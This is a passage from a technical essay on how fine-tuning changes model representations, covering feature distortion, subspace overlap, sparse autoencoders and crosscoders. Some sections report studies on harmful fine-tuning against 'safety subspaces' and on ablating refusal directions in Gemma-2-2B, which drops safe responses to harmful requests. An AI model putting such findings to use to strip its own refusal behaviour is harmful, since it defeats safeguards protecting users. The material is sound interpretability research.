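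We also need to fix the other choices that affect the score in advance, including the inputs, the scaling and the number of principal components. If the comparison fits a rotation or a linear map, we should fit it on some of the inputs and test it on the rest, and do the same for the baseline. Before looking at the successor, it also helps to erase the property from a copy of the base model's activations and see how far the score falls. For the activation (0.2c, n), erasing c would lower CKA only from 1 to 0.999, so we would know in advance that a high CKA could not show that c had survived.

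## Which subspaces does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a representation more than others. In a linear network, it can change activations only along input directions that occur in the fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) derived predictions from this for a network with two linear layers and tested them on image classifiers.

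### Why some activations stay where they were

Their network computes the output vᵀBx from an input x with d entries. The matrix B, the feature extractor, turns x into k hidden activations, and v is the readout. If X holds the fine-tuning inputs, one per row, and Y the correct outputs, the loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². Its gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Every row of the gradient with respect to B is a weighted sum of fine-tuning inputs. If an input direction u is orthogonal to all of these inputs, then Xu = 0 and the gradient multiplied by u is zero, so gradient descent never changes Bu, the hidden activation for u. The activations for the fine-tuning inputs do change, and so does the readout, which all inputs share. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*.

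Suppose the small network can detect c from either of two input signals. On familiar inputs, the first signal equals c and the second is zero, and on unfamiliar inputs the reverse is true. Neuron 1 adds the two signals, so it equals c on both kinds of input. A developer then sets the readout to zero and fine-tunes the network to output c using only familiar inputs.

Let b be neuron 1's weight on the first signal and v its readout weight. If the training steps are very small, b² − v² stays constant. It starts at 1, and training ends when bv = 1, which gives b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.

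| What we train | Neuron 1, familiar | Neuron 1, unfamiliar | Output, familiar | Output, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.27c | c | c | 0.79c |
| Readout only | c | c | c | c |
| Readout first, then all weights | c | c | c | c |

Training all the weights makes the output 21% too small on unfamiliar inputs, even though the hidden activations for those inputs never changed. Adjusting the readout can't fix this without making the outputs on familiar inputs worse, because the readout can only compensate for a change that is the same for every input.

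### The error on unfamiliar inputs

Kumar and colleagues judge a pretrained feature extractor by its distance from an ideal one:

d(B, B′) = min_U ‖B − UB′‖₂.

Here U is any rotation, both matrices have perpendicular unit rows, and ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value. The distance is the largest difference in hidden activations that an input of length 1 can cause, after choosing the rotation that makes this difference smallest. The distance ignores rotations because the readout can undo them.

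Let B₀ and v₀ be the extractor and readout at the start of fine-tuning, and B⋆ and v⋆ the ideal ones, with d(B₀, B⋆) ≤ ε. Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on the mean squared error L on unfamiliar inputs:

√L ≥ √σ × [(cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε].

The other quantities are:

- σ is the smallest singular value of the average of xxᵀ over the unfamiliar inputs. It is above zero if they vary in every direction.
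- θ is the largest principal angle between the input directions that B₀ reads and those absent from the fine-tuning data.
- φ measures how far the starting readout is from the ideal one, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.
- w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the ideal map from input to output.

If the pretrained features are perfect, ε is 0 and the bound is positive whenever cos θ and φ are. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't remove the error. The proof depends on the readout and the features changing together. If the readout stays far from the ideal one, the network is wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If it moves close to the ideal one, the features of familiar inputs must also have changed a lot, and the network is wrong on those inputs.

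The remedy is to make φ small before the features change. Kumar and colleagues first train the readout with the feature extractor frozen, then fine-tune everything. They prove that this leaves no error on unfamiliar inputs if the features are perfect and some mild conditions hold. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features, so the experiments matter more in that case.

The experiments covered ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, such as sketches and photographs of the same objects:

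| Method | Average accuracy, familiar | Average accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning still did worse than training the readout alone (61.3% against 67.1%), even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose its stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poorer or when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones, which is consistent with the theory.

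### Persistence on some inputs but not others

The same mechanism can leave a representation intact on one group of inputs and reverse it on another. Suppose neuron 1 in the small network has half its usual activation and the readout weight is 2, so the output is still c. Fine-tuning the network to output −c on familiar inputs keeps b² − v² at −3.75 and ends with b = −0.5 and v = 2. Neuron 1 is then −c/2 on familiar inputs but still c/2 on unfamiliar ones. A frozen probe that detects c from the sign of neuron 1 is therefore wrong on every familiar input and right on every unfamiliar one.

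A developer who tested this probe only on old data unlike the fine-tuning set would conclude that the representation had survived, while one who tested it only on the fine-tuning data would conclude that it had not. The test therefore needs both kinds of data, with a separate score for each.

The division is much less sharp in real networks. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, on photographs of animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar types, such as black bears, and 0.0167 for unfamiliar types, such as polar bears. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones moved 89% as far. Inputs that look different can share many directions inside a deep network, so updates for one can affect the other. Training the readout first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

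### The strongest directions in the weights

Other studies examine whether fine-tuning preserves the directions that a layer uses most strongly. A singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix into pairs of directions, ordered by strength. In each pair, the layer reads one direction from its input and writes the other to its output. The few strongest pairs define the layer's dominant input and output subspaces.

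*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci et al., 2026) compared these subspaces in models pretrained on satellite data and models pretrained on ordinary images. Its Spectral Stability Index (SSI) is the projection overlap from the previous section, computed between the 32 strongest directions before and after fine-tuning and averaged over the input and output sides. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces in a layer 768 neurons wide would score about 0.04.

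After full fine-tuning, the average SSI was about 0.55 for the satellite models and 0.99 for the ordinary image models. A high score can also mean that the model has hardly learned the new task, so Turkoglu and colleagues repeated some runs at different learning rates. DINOv3, an ordinary image model, reached its best performance on two photograph tasks at learning rates where its SSI was still above 0.99. Its SSI stayed above 0.93 even at rates high enough to harm performance.

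Two satellite models, AnySat and Presto, identified crops most accurately when fine-tuning had changed their dominant subspaces. At the lowest learning rate, their SSI was about 0.9. AnySat reached its best accuracy at an SSI of 0.24, and Presto at the lowest SSI in its series of runs.

The size of the weight change doesn't fully explain these losses. For seven satellite models on the crop task, Turkoglu and colleagues replaced each weight update with a random one of the same size. Average SSI was 0.67 in attention layers and 0.72 in feed-forward layers after the random updates, compared with 0.39 and 0.37 after the real ones. Fine-tuning evidently changed the dominant directions more than random updates of the same size did.

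The type of task doesn't fully explain preservation either. When both groups of models learned the same two satellite tasks from colour images, DINOv3's SSI was 0.97 on one and 0.76 on the other, higher than any satellite model's, and it was also more accurate. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored only 0.61 and 0.12. Preservation seems to depend on how well the pretrained features suit the new task, although the two DINO models also differ in architecture and training.

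Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *CERSA* that ordinary image models also kept their dominant subspaces through fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned ViT-Large, a vision transformer, on eight image tasks and compared its query, key and value matrices before and after. For each matrix, they took the subspaces that hold 95% of the total squared singular values. On every task, the subspaces from before and after fine-tuning overlapped by more than 99.5% on average, for both input and output directions.

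These subspaces are large, so part of the overlap comes from their size. Keeping even 90% of the sum of the squared singular values takes about 287 of the 1,024 dimensions on average, and random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.28. Size can't explain all of the overlap, because it also stayed above 0.9 for smaller subspaces in three layers that Ge and colleagues examined more closely.

Ge and colleagues also have a stake in the result. Their method, CERSA, saves memory during fine-tuning by freezing the dominant subspaces and training only a small matrix between them. It can match full fine-tuning only if full fine-tuning leaves those subspaces nearly unchanged. Their measurement is more credible because it agrees with the results for ordinary image models in *Reuse or Relearn?*, but the results for satellite models show that we can't assume the subspaces are this stable in every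 model.

Both sets of measurements concern weight matrices, which only partly determine a layer's activations. Turkoglu and colleagues compared SSI with the CKA of the activations on one satellite task and found a correlation of 0.92, but across only five models. This suggests that weight overlap is a useful indicator of the activations' overall geometry, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular property.

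### How far different kinds of fine-tuning move a model

Reinforcement learning appears to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

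Some weights appear unchanged partly because these models store numbers in a 16-bit format. In that format, a weight near 0.016 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a smaller change can disappear when a developer saves the model. The comparison between training methods is still informative because both used the same format.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the training data. Reinforcement learning usually trains on text the model produced, or on text close to it, so the model needs less adjustment. Supervised training on the best of a model's own answers also gave sparse updates, which supports this explanation. Penalizing changes in output probabilities and limiting gradient size, two common techniques for keeping a model close to its starting point, had little effect on sparsity.

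Which weights change seems partly predictable. In two reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. At least 90% of the resulting weights matched those of the full run, and all of them matched to within 0.0001.

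An update that changes few weights can still change many directions. The reinforcement-learning updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect nearly every direction in a layer's input or output. In an extreme case, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters 0.02% of its entries but can rescale every neuron separately. A low-rank adapter, by contrast, can alter every entry of the combined matrix but only a few directions of the output. Ranking the methods by how many weights they change could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how many directions they change.

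Low-rank adapters may also disturb old abilities less. When Ge and colleagues fine-tuned models on one image dataset and tested them on three others, accuracy fell on average by 17.8% of its original value after full fine-tuning and by 2.3% with adapters. But these figures measure only accuracy, and adapters can still change the weights in distinctive ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues, cited by Turkoglu and colleagues, found that adapters can match full fine-tuning on a task while introducing "intruder" directions, which are strong new singular directions specific to adapters.

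These results don't let us compare instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and adapters on a single scale. The language-model figures count weights, while the adapter figures come from image classifiers and measure accuracy. To compare the methods, we would need to train a separate copy of one base model with each, on the same task and to the same performance, and then compare the activations.

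### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that a model's safe behaviour has its own subspace, which a developer could protect while training continues. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models.

They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They took the strongest directions of this difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the candidate subspace.

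The candidate subspace contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, and no more of either than random directions did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful update. But the part of each update inside the candidate subspace had a larger effect than the part in random directions, producing larger gains in mathematics after mathematical training and more harmful answers after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general.

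They also removed the candidate subspace from updates produced by training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Harmfulness fell, but so did performance in mathematics. Removing the candidate directions lowered mathematics performance more than removing random ones did, and it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

To check whether the aligned models had a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of the updates. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, although one might expect the alignment and harmful updates to share a subspace because they push safety in opposite directions. In models they had trained only on safe responses, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematical one.

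These results undermine claims that a particular behaviour's subspace survived fine-tuning. If a subspace consists of the strongest directions of an alignment update, its preservation is no more evidence about safety than about mathematics. A claim about safety in particular requires a comparison with the subspaces of unrelated behaviours, and evidence that disturbing the subspace affects safety more than it affects other abilities.

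Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations from mathematics prompts with those from two sets of harmful prompts. The dominant subspaces of the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with that of the mathematics prompts. This can't establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable, because two groups of inputs can share a dominant subspace and still be linearly separable. In the small network, the inputs with c = +1 span the same plane as those with c = −1, so their overlap is 1, yet neuron 1 separates them perfectly. Harmful and harmless prompts could likewise differ along a direction inside a subspace they share.

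### Dominant and task-relevant subspaces

A dominant subspace contains the directions with the largest overall effect on activations or weights. A task-relevant subspace contains the directions that carry the property we care about, which may or may not be the same directions.

If the weights that produce the activation (0.2c, n) from the previous section are 0.2 and 1, the direction of n accounts for 1/1.04, or 96%, of the total squared singular values, so the 95% rule in *CERSA* would select that direction alone. If fine-tuning erases c, the selected subspace stays the same and the overlap is 1. If fine-tuning instead moves n to neuron 3 and leaves c where it was, the overlap on the output side falls to 0, although c is as readable as before.

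Experiments also show that a real model can learn most of a new task while its most dominant directions stay fixed. Ge and colleagues trained ViT-Large along either the strongest directions they had retained or an equal number of weaker ones. Average accuracy on three tasks was 90.1% with the strongest directions and 89.1% with the weaker ones. A model could presumably also lose an old task while its dominant directions stay fixed. The 17.8% loss after full fine-tuning may be an example, since the query, key and value matrices kept almost all of their dominant subspaces. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Ge and colleagues did not report the overlap for the feed-forward matrices, which full fine-tuning also changed.

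To test whether c survived, we have to select the subspace using c. One simple choice is the difference between the average activations for c = +1 and c = −1 in the base model, which is (0.4, 0) in this example. The gap between the two averages along that direction falls from 0.4 to 0 if fine-tuning erases c, and stays at 0.4 if only n moves. We should measure the gap separately on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data and inputs that don't, because c may survive on only one kind of input.

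## Can learned feature dictionaries show which features survived?

Measuring the gap between two averages requires inputs labelled with c, so it only works for properties someone has thought of in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of feature directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. If these features matched what the model represents, we could compare the lists from before and after fine-tuning to see which features survived.

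### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. From an activation x, the encoder computes a list of feature activations

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

and the decoder uses them to reconstruct x:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z shows how strongly one feature fires, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero. One method adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the entries. A *TopK* SAE instead keeps the k largest entries for each input, and *BatchTopK* keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 65,536 features, of which 100 fire on each token.

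Four features are enough to reconstruct the small network's activations exactly. They are c+, c−, n+ and n−, with directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). The feature c+ fires when c = +1, c− fires when c = −1, and n+ and n− do the same for n. On every input, one c feature and one n feature fire, each with strength 1.

To compare a base model with its successor, we can apply the base model's dictionary to the successor, train a separate dictionary on each model and match their features, or train a *crosscoder*, which is a single dictionary for both models.

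### Applying the base model's dictionary to the successor

In an early test of transfer, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced activations in a middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The model's loss was 1.70 with its own activations and 10.37 with them set to zero. Reconstructions from the base model's dictionary gave nearly the same loss as those from a dictionary trained on the chat model, although more features fired in the base model's dictionary. The result was similar for Qwen1.5 0.5B.

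Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusual amount. In every model, it also failed for activations with very large norms, which occurred mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of the activations, but Kissane and colleagues had to exclude them from most of their measurements. Fixing the large-norm failure in Mistral took only 5 million more tokens of training on the base dictionary, compared with the 800 million needed to train a dictionary from scratch.

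These results show that the base model's directions can still describe most of the chat model's activations, but not that each feature still fires on the same inputs. Galichin and colleagues investigated that question in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text increased the share of variance that the base dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Both increases were very small for Qwen2.5, possibly because its base models had already been trained on many conversations.

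Galichin and colleagues then ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the depth of the layer. For these tokens they calculated two ratios:

- The *explained ratio* divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed.
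- The *intersection ratio* is the Jaccard index of the features that fire in the two models. It was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features firing in each model, this means that the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

In *feature drift*, features remain relevant but fire in different contexts or with different strengths. If features drift this way, fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and does not need to create new ones.

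But a rotation could produce the same two ratios. In the rotated successor of the small network, the activation is ((c+n)/√2, (c−n)/√2, 0, 0). The old dictionary still reconstructs it exactly, so the explained ratio is 0.

| c | n | Features firing in the base model | Feature firing in the turned successor | Intersection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | c+, n+ | c+ | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | c+, n− | n+ | 0 |
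| −1 | +1 | c−, n+ | n− | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | c−, n− | c− | 0.5 |

The average intersection ratio is 0.25, well within the range found in the real models. Both c and n are intact and have rotated within their plane. But the feature n+ now fires only when n is −1, so anyone who trusted the old labels would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had given n+ a new function. An exact rotation of this kind is unlikely in a real residual stream, but smaller rotations could explain some of the drift.

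#### Refusal as a test case

The evidence for drift is stronger when the features that changed also affect behaviour. Galichin and colleagues tested this with refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then selected the 64 features of the base dictionary that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They fitted a weighted sum of each set's directions to the refusal direction.

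| | Features selected in the chat model | Features selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe responses to harmful requests after removing the sum from the activations | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Share of harmless requests refused after adding the sum | about 0.5 | below 0.05 |

Before any intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the first sum had about the same effect as removing the refusal direction, so directions that were already in the base dictionary are enough to control refusal.

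Fine-tuning may still have added something new, because the sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction and so accounts for just 26% of that direction's squared length. The two models also received different prompts, because base models have no chat template. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations at the last token of its template and the base model's at a line break. These differences may explain part of the difference between the two sets of features.

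### Why good reconstruction does not determine the features

The turned successor is an instance of a general problem. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive it for a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE with no ReLU and no sparsity. Its k feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix W. The feature activations are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now let Q be any rotation of the k features and replace W with W′ = WQ. Then

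W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so the reconstruction is the same for every x. But the feature activations become z′ = Qᵀz, which can change every one of them.

A linear probe refitted on all the features can undo the rotation, but a probe on a single feature can fail completely, because the rotation may have spread the information it needs over many features. Reconstruction therefore determines the subspace but not the features inside it.

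When a linear dictionary from the base model does worse on the successor than a newly fitted one with the same number of features, the best subspace for reconstruction has changed. If the activation of the small network changes from (c, n, 0, 0) to (0, n, c, 0), the old two-dimensional dictionary cannot reconstruct c and leaves half of the variance unexplained, while a new one reconstructs everything. Successful transfer shows only that the old subspace still contains most of the variance.

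#### How far sparsity helps

Real SAEs can't rotate freely like this because most rotations make more features fire. Sparsity can therefore select one of the many dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, but it may not be the one we would have chosen. The table below compares the dictionary that has separate features for c and n with the same dictionary rotated by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct every input exactly.

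| Inputs | Dictionary | Average number of features firing | Average total of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and n are always +1 or −1 | Separate | 2 | 2 |
| c and n are always +1 or −1 | Rotated | 1 | 1.41 |
| c and n are each 1 on 10% of inputs and otherwise 0 | Separate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c and n are each 1 on 10% of inputs and otherwise 0 | Rotated | 0.37 | 0.27 |

When c and n are rare and independent, the sparsest dictionary has a separate feature for each. In the original small network, where both properties have a value on every input, the sparsest dictionary has one feature for each combination of c and n, and no feature for c alone. Sparsity works best for properties that are absent from most inputs. If fine-tuning makes a property more or less common in the text the model writes, it could also change which dictionary is sparsest without changing how the model represents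 anything.

Even when one dictionary is the sparsest, training may not find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, using the one-to-one matching also used to compare neurons. The SAEs learned different sets of features, and the differences seemed to grow with SAE size. The paper attributes this to the loss function's many local optima and concludes that SAEs do not uncover a universal set of features. It recommends treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide activations into categories that can be divided further.

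#### Adapting an old dictionary

Continuing to train the base model's dictionary on the successor avoids the problem of different random starts, but the features can still change. Gupte and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each model for five rounds on text generated by its own previous version, and trained a control for the same number of steps on real text. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on real text was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's.

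Compared with the control, the original dictionary reconstructed Pythia's activations worse in each round. Further training of the dictionary removed most of this gap. A probe that used all of the adapted dictionary's features also recovered, but probes restricted to the best one, two or five features did not. The information was still present, but it had become less concentrated in single features. In Gemma, the effects varied between layers and measures. Training on a model's own text for five rounds is a harsher change than most fine-tuning, which may not produce effects of the same size. But a developer who adapts an old dictionary after ordinary fine-tuning can't assume that low reconstruction error means its features have kept their meaning.

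### Matching two separately trained dictionaries

A simple way to count surviving features is to train a dictionary on each model and look for pairs of features that fire together. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories, then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate dictionary of 16,384 features on each of the four models.

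Horn and Elliott say that a feature *persists* if its activations correlate at more than 0.8 with those of some feature in the later model. A feature in the earlier model *disappears* if it has no such match in the later one, and a feature in the later model *emerges* if it has no such match in the earlier one. They chose the threshold after inspecting pairs of features by hand.

Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, 1,210 features matched a feature in one of the fine-tuned models. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. A feature for assigning a value to a variable persisted in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. A feature for Python's "except" clauses disappeared in the Lua model, where its closest match had a correlation of only 0.41. That match still responded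 to "except" but was much more active on other tokens, so the old feature may have broadened or merged with another one.

The 6% figure needs to be compared with the share of features that persist when we train a second dictionary on the same base model. Horn and Elliott don't report that share, and the results on random starts suggest that it could be well below 100%. In the small network, for example, the feature c+ has a correlation of only 0.58 with the feature for "c = +1 and n = +1" in the rotated dictionary. By the 0.8 rule, all four original features would have disappeared and four new ones emerged, although the model never changed.

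The Lua model's dictionary was also trained on Lua code in addition to the base model's text, while the base model's dictionary had no Lua code. Some of the new features may therefore come from the added Lua code rather than from any change in the model. It would be better to train several dictionaries on each model with the same text, and to count a feature as lost only if it recurs across the base model's dictionaries but is missing from the fine-tuned model's.

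### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for comparing models in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined how far we can trust its results. For each input, the encoder reads the activations of both models and computes a single set of feature activations f_j. The decoder then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

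ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base and ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat.

If a feature is useful for only one model, its direction vector for the other model should shrink towards zero. The standard test therefore compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)).

A feature counts as base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is between 0.9 and 1. This means the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one for a shared feature, and at most 20% as long for a base-only or chat-only feature. Features between these ranges have no label.

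| Change to c in the small network | ‖d_base‖ | ‖d_chat‖ | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Moved from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Stretched to 3c | 1 | 3 | 0.83 | None |
| Erased | 1 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Absent before fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | 1 | Chat-only |

The feature in the second row is "shared" and fires on the same inputs in both models, but its two directions are perpendicular. Since the "shared" label doesn't indicate location, we also need the cosine similarity between d_base and d_chat to test for subspace persistence.

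### How shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which an L1 penalty can produce a chat-only feature although the base model also has it.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a feature that is weak in the base model from that model's reconstruction. Suppose c has size 0.3 in the base model and size 1 in the chat model. If the training loss is half the squared error plus 0.4 times the size of the reconstruction, the best reconstruction of a feature of size s has size s − 0.4, or zero if s is less than 0.4. The crosscoder then reconstructs c with size 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Δ is 1, so c looks entirely new. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.85 and c would have no label. The part of c missing from the base model's reconstruction remains in that model's reconstruction error.

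In *latent decoupling*, a crosscoder learns separate base-only and chat-only features for a concept that both models share. Suppose a single shared feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. The L1 penalty multiplies the feature's strength by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 2. If the crosscoder instead learns two identical features, one for each model, each adds 1 to the penalty and the total is still 2. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the base-only and chat-only directions.

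BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalise the length of the direction vectors, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. It also limits the number of features that fire, and a pair of duplicate features uses up twice as much of that limit as one shared feature.

#### Checking whether a feature is really new

To detect the two artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. For each chat-only feature, they look for the multiple β of its contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations:

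β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖².

They calculate β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations. In a simple case where the concept is either absent or present at a fixed size, β is that size times the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. The ratio β_base/β_chat is therefore near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one equally present in both.

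Two versions of this ratio help tell the artefacts apart. The *error ratio* uses what the rest of the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's reconstructions, and a high value indicates latent decoupling. A feature counts as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the example of complete shrinkage, the error ratio is 0.3, so c would correctly fail the test.

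Latent Scaling can misclassify a feature that moved as a new one, because it checks the base model only along the chat model's direction. If c moves from neuron 1 to neuron 3 and the crosscoder learns a separate feature for each location, the base model has no activity along the new direction. Both ratios are then 0, and Latent Scaling classifies the feature at neuron 3 as chat-specific even though the base model already represented c. A high ratio is good evidence that a feature is not new, but a low ratio could mean either that it is new or that it has moved.

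#### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 features firing per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, but most of them failed at least one of the two checks. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed. The researchers also compared the 3,176 L1 features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest Δ. More of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they tried. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning or trained further on medical text.

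They also tested whether the supposedly new features explain the chat model's behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, adding the half of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result.

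The relative length of the two vectors is informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder but misleading in an L1 crosscoder, so earlier counts of new features from L1 crosscoders are probably too high. BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared features, because it selects features by their total benefit to both models. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over a chat-only feature that reduces the chat model's loss by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they found more chat-only features but also more latent decoupling, and the number of features that passed both checks did not increase.

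### What the dictionary leaves out

A list of features describes only the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. When Minder and colleagues added all of the crosscoder's features, the divergence from the chat model fell by 59% over whole responses. The divergence fell slightly more when they transferred only the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part the crosscoder does not describe. So the error contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features do. Near the start of a response, however, the features reduced the divergence by 78%, and the error reduced it by much less.

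If fine-tuning adds a direction that the frozen base dictionary does not contain, the dictionary can only approximate it with old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. An important addition may leave only a small error, because a weak property such as c in (0.2c, n) accounts for little of the variance. An inventory of surviving features should therefore include a test of how much the model's output depends on that error.

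### New features and old features that fire differently

The findings on refusal in Gemma 2 2B seem to conflict. Minder and colleagues found several refusal features that the crosscoder assigned only to the chat model, including one for harmful requests and one for stereotypes. Galichin and colleagues, however, controlled refusal in the same chat model using features from the base model's dictionary.

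Both results could describe the same change. A base dictionary contains only old directions, so the change shows up as old features firing differently. A crosscoder has to use the same feature activations for both models, so if an old direction starts firing on new inputs, the crosscoder may need a separate chat-only feature for those inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a newly learned feature from an existing one that now fires differently. To separate the two cases, we can run the base model on a wide range of inputs and check whether the chat-only feature's direction ever fires. If it fires on some other kind of input, fine-tuning has changed when it fires. If it never fires, the direction is probably new, or at least newly used.

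The chat template makes this harder. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mostly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Many of these features may be new because the tokens had no particular role before chat training. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone brought its predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the better half of the 3,176 features did.

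### When a slightly tilted feature counts as the same one

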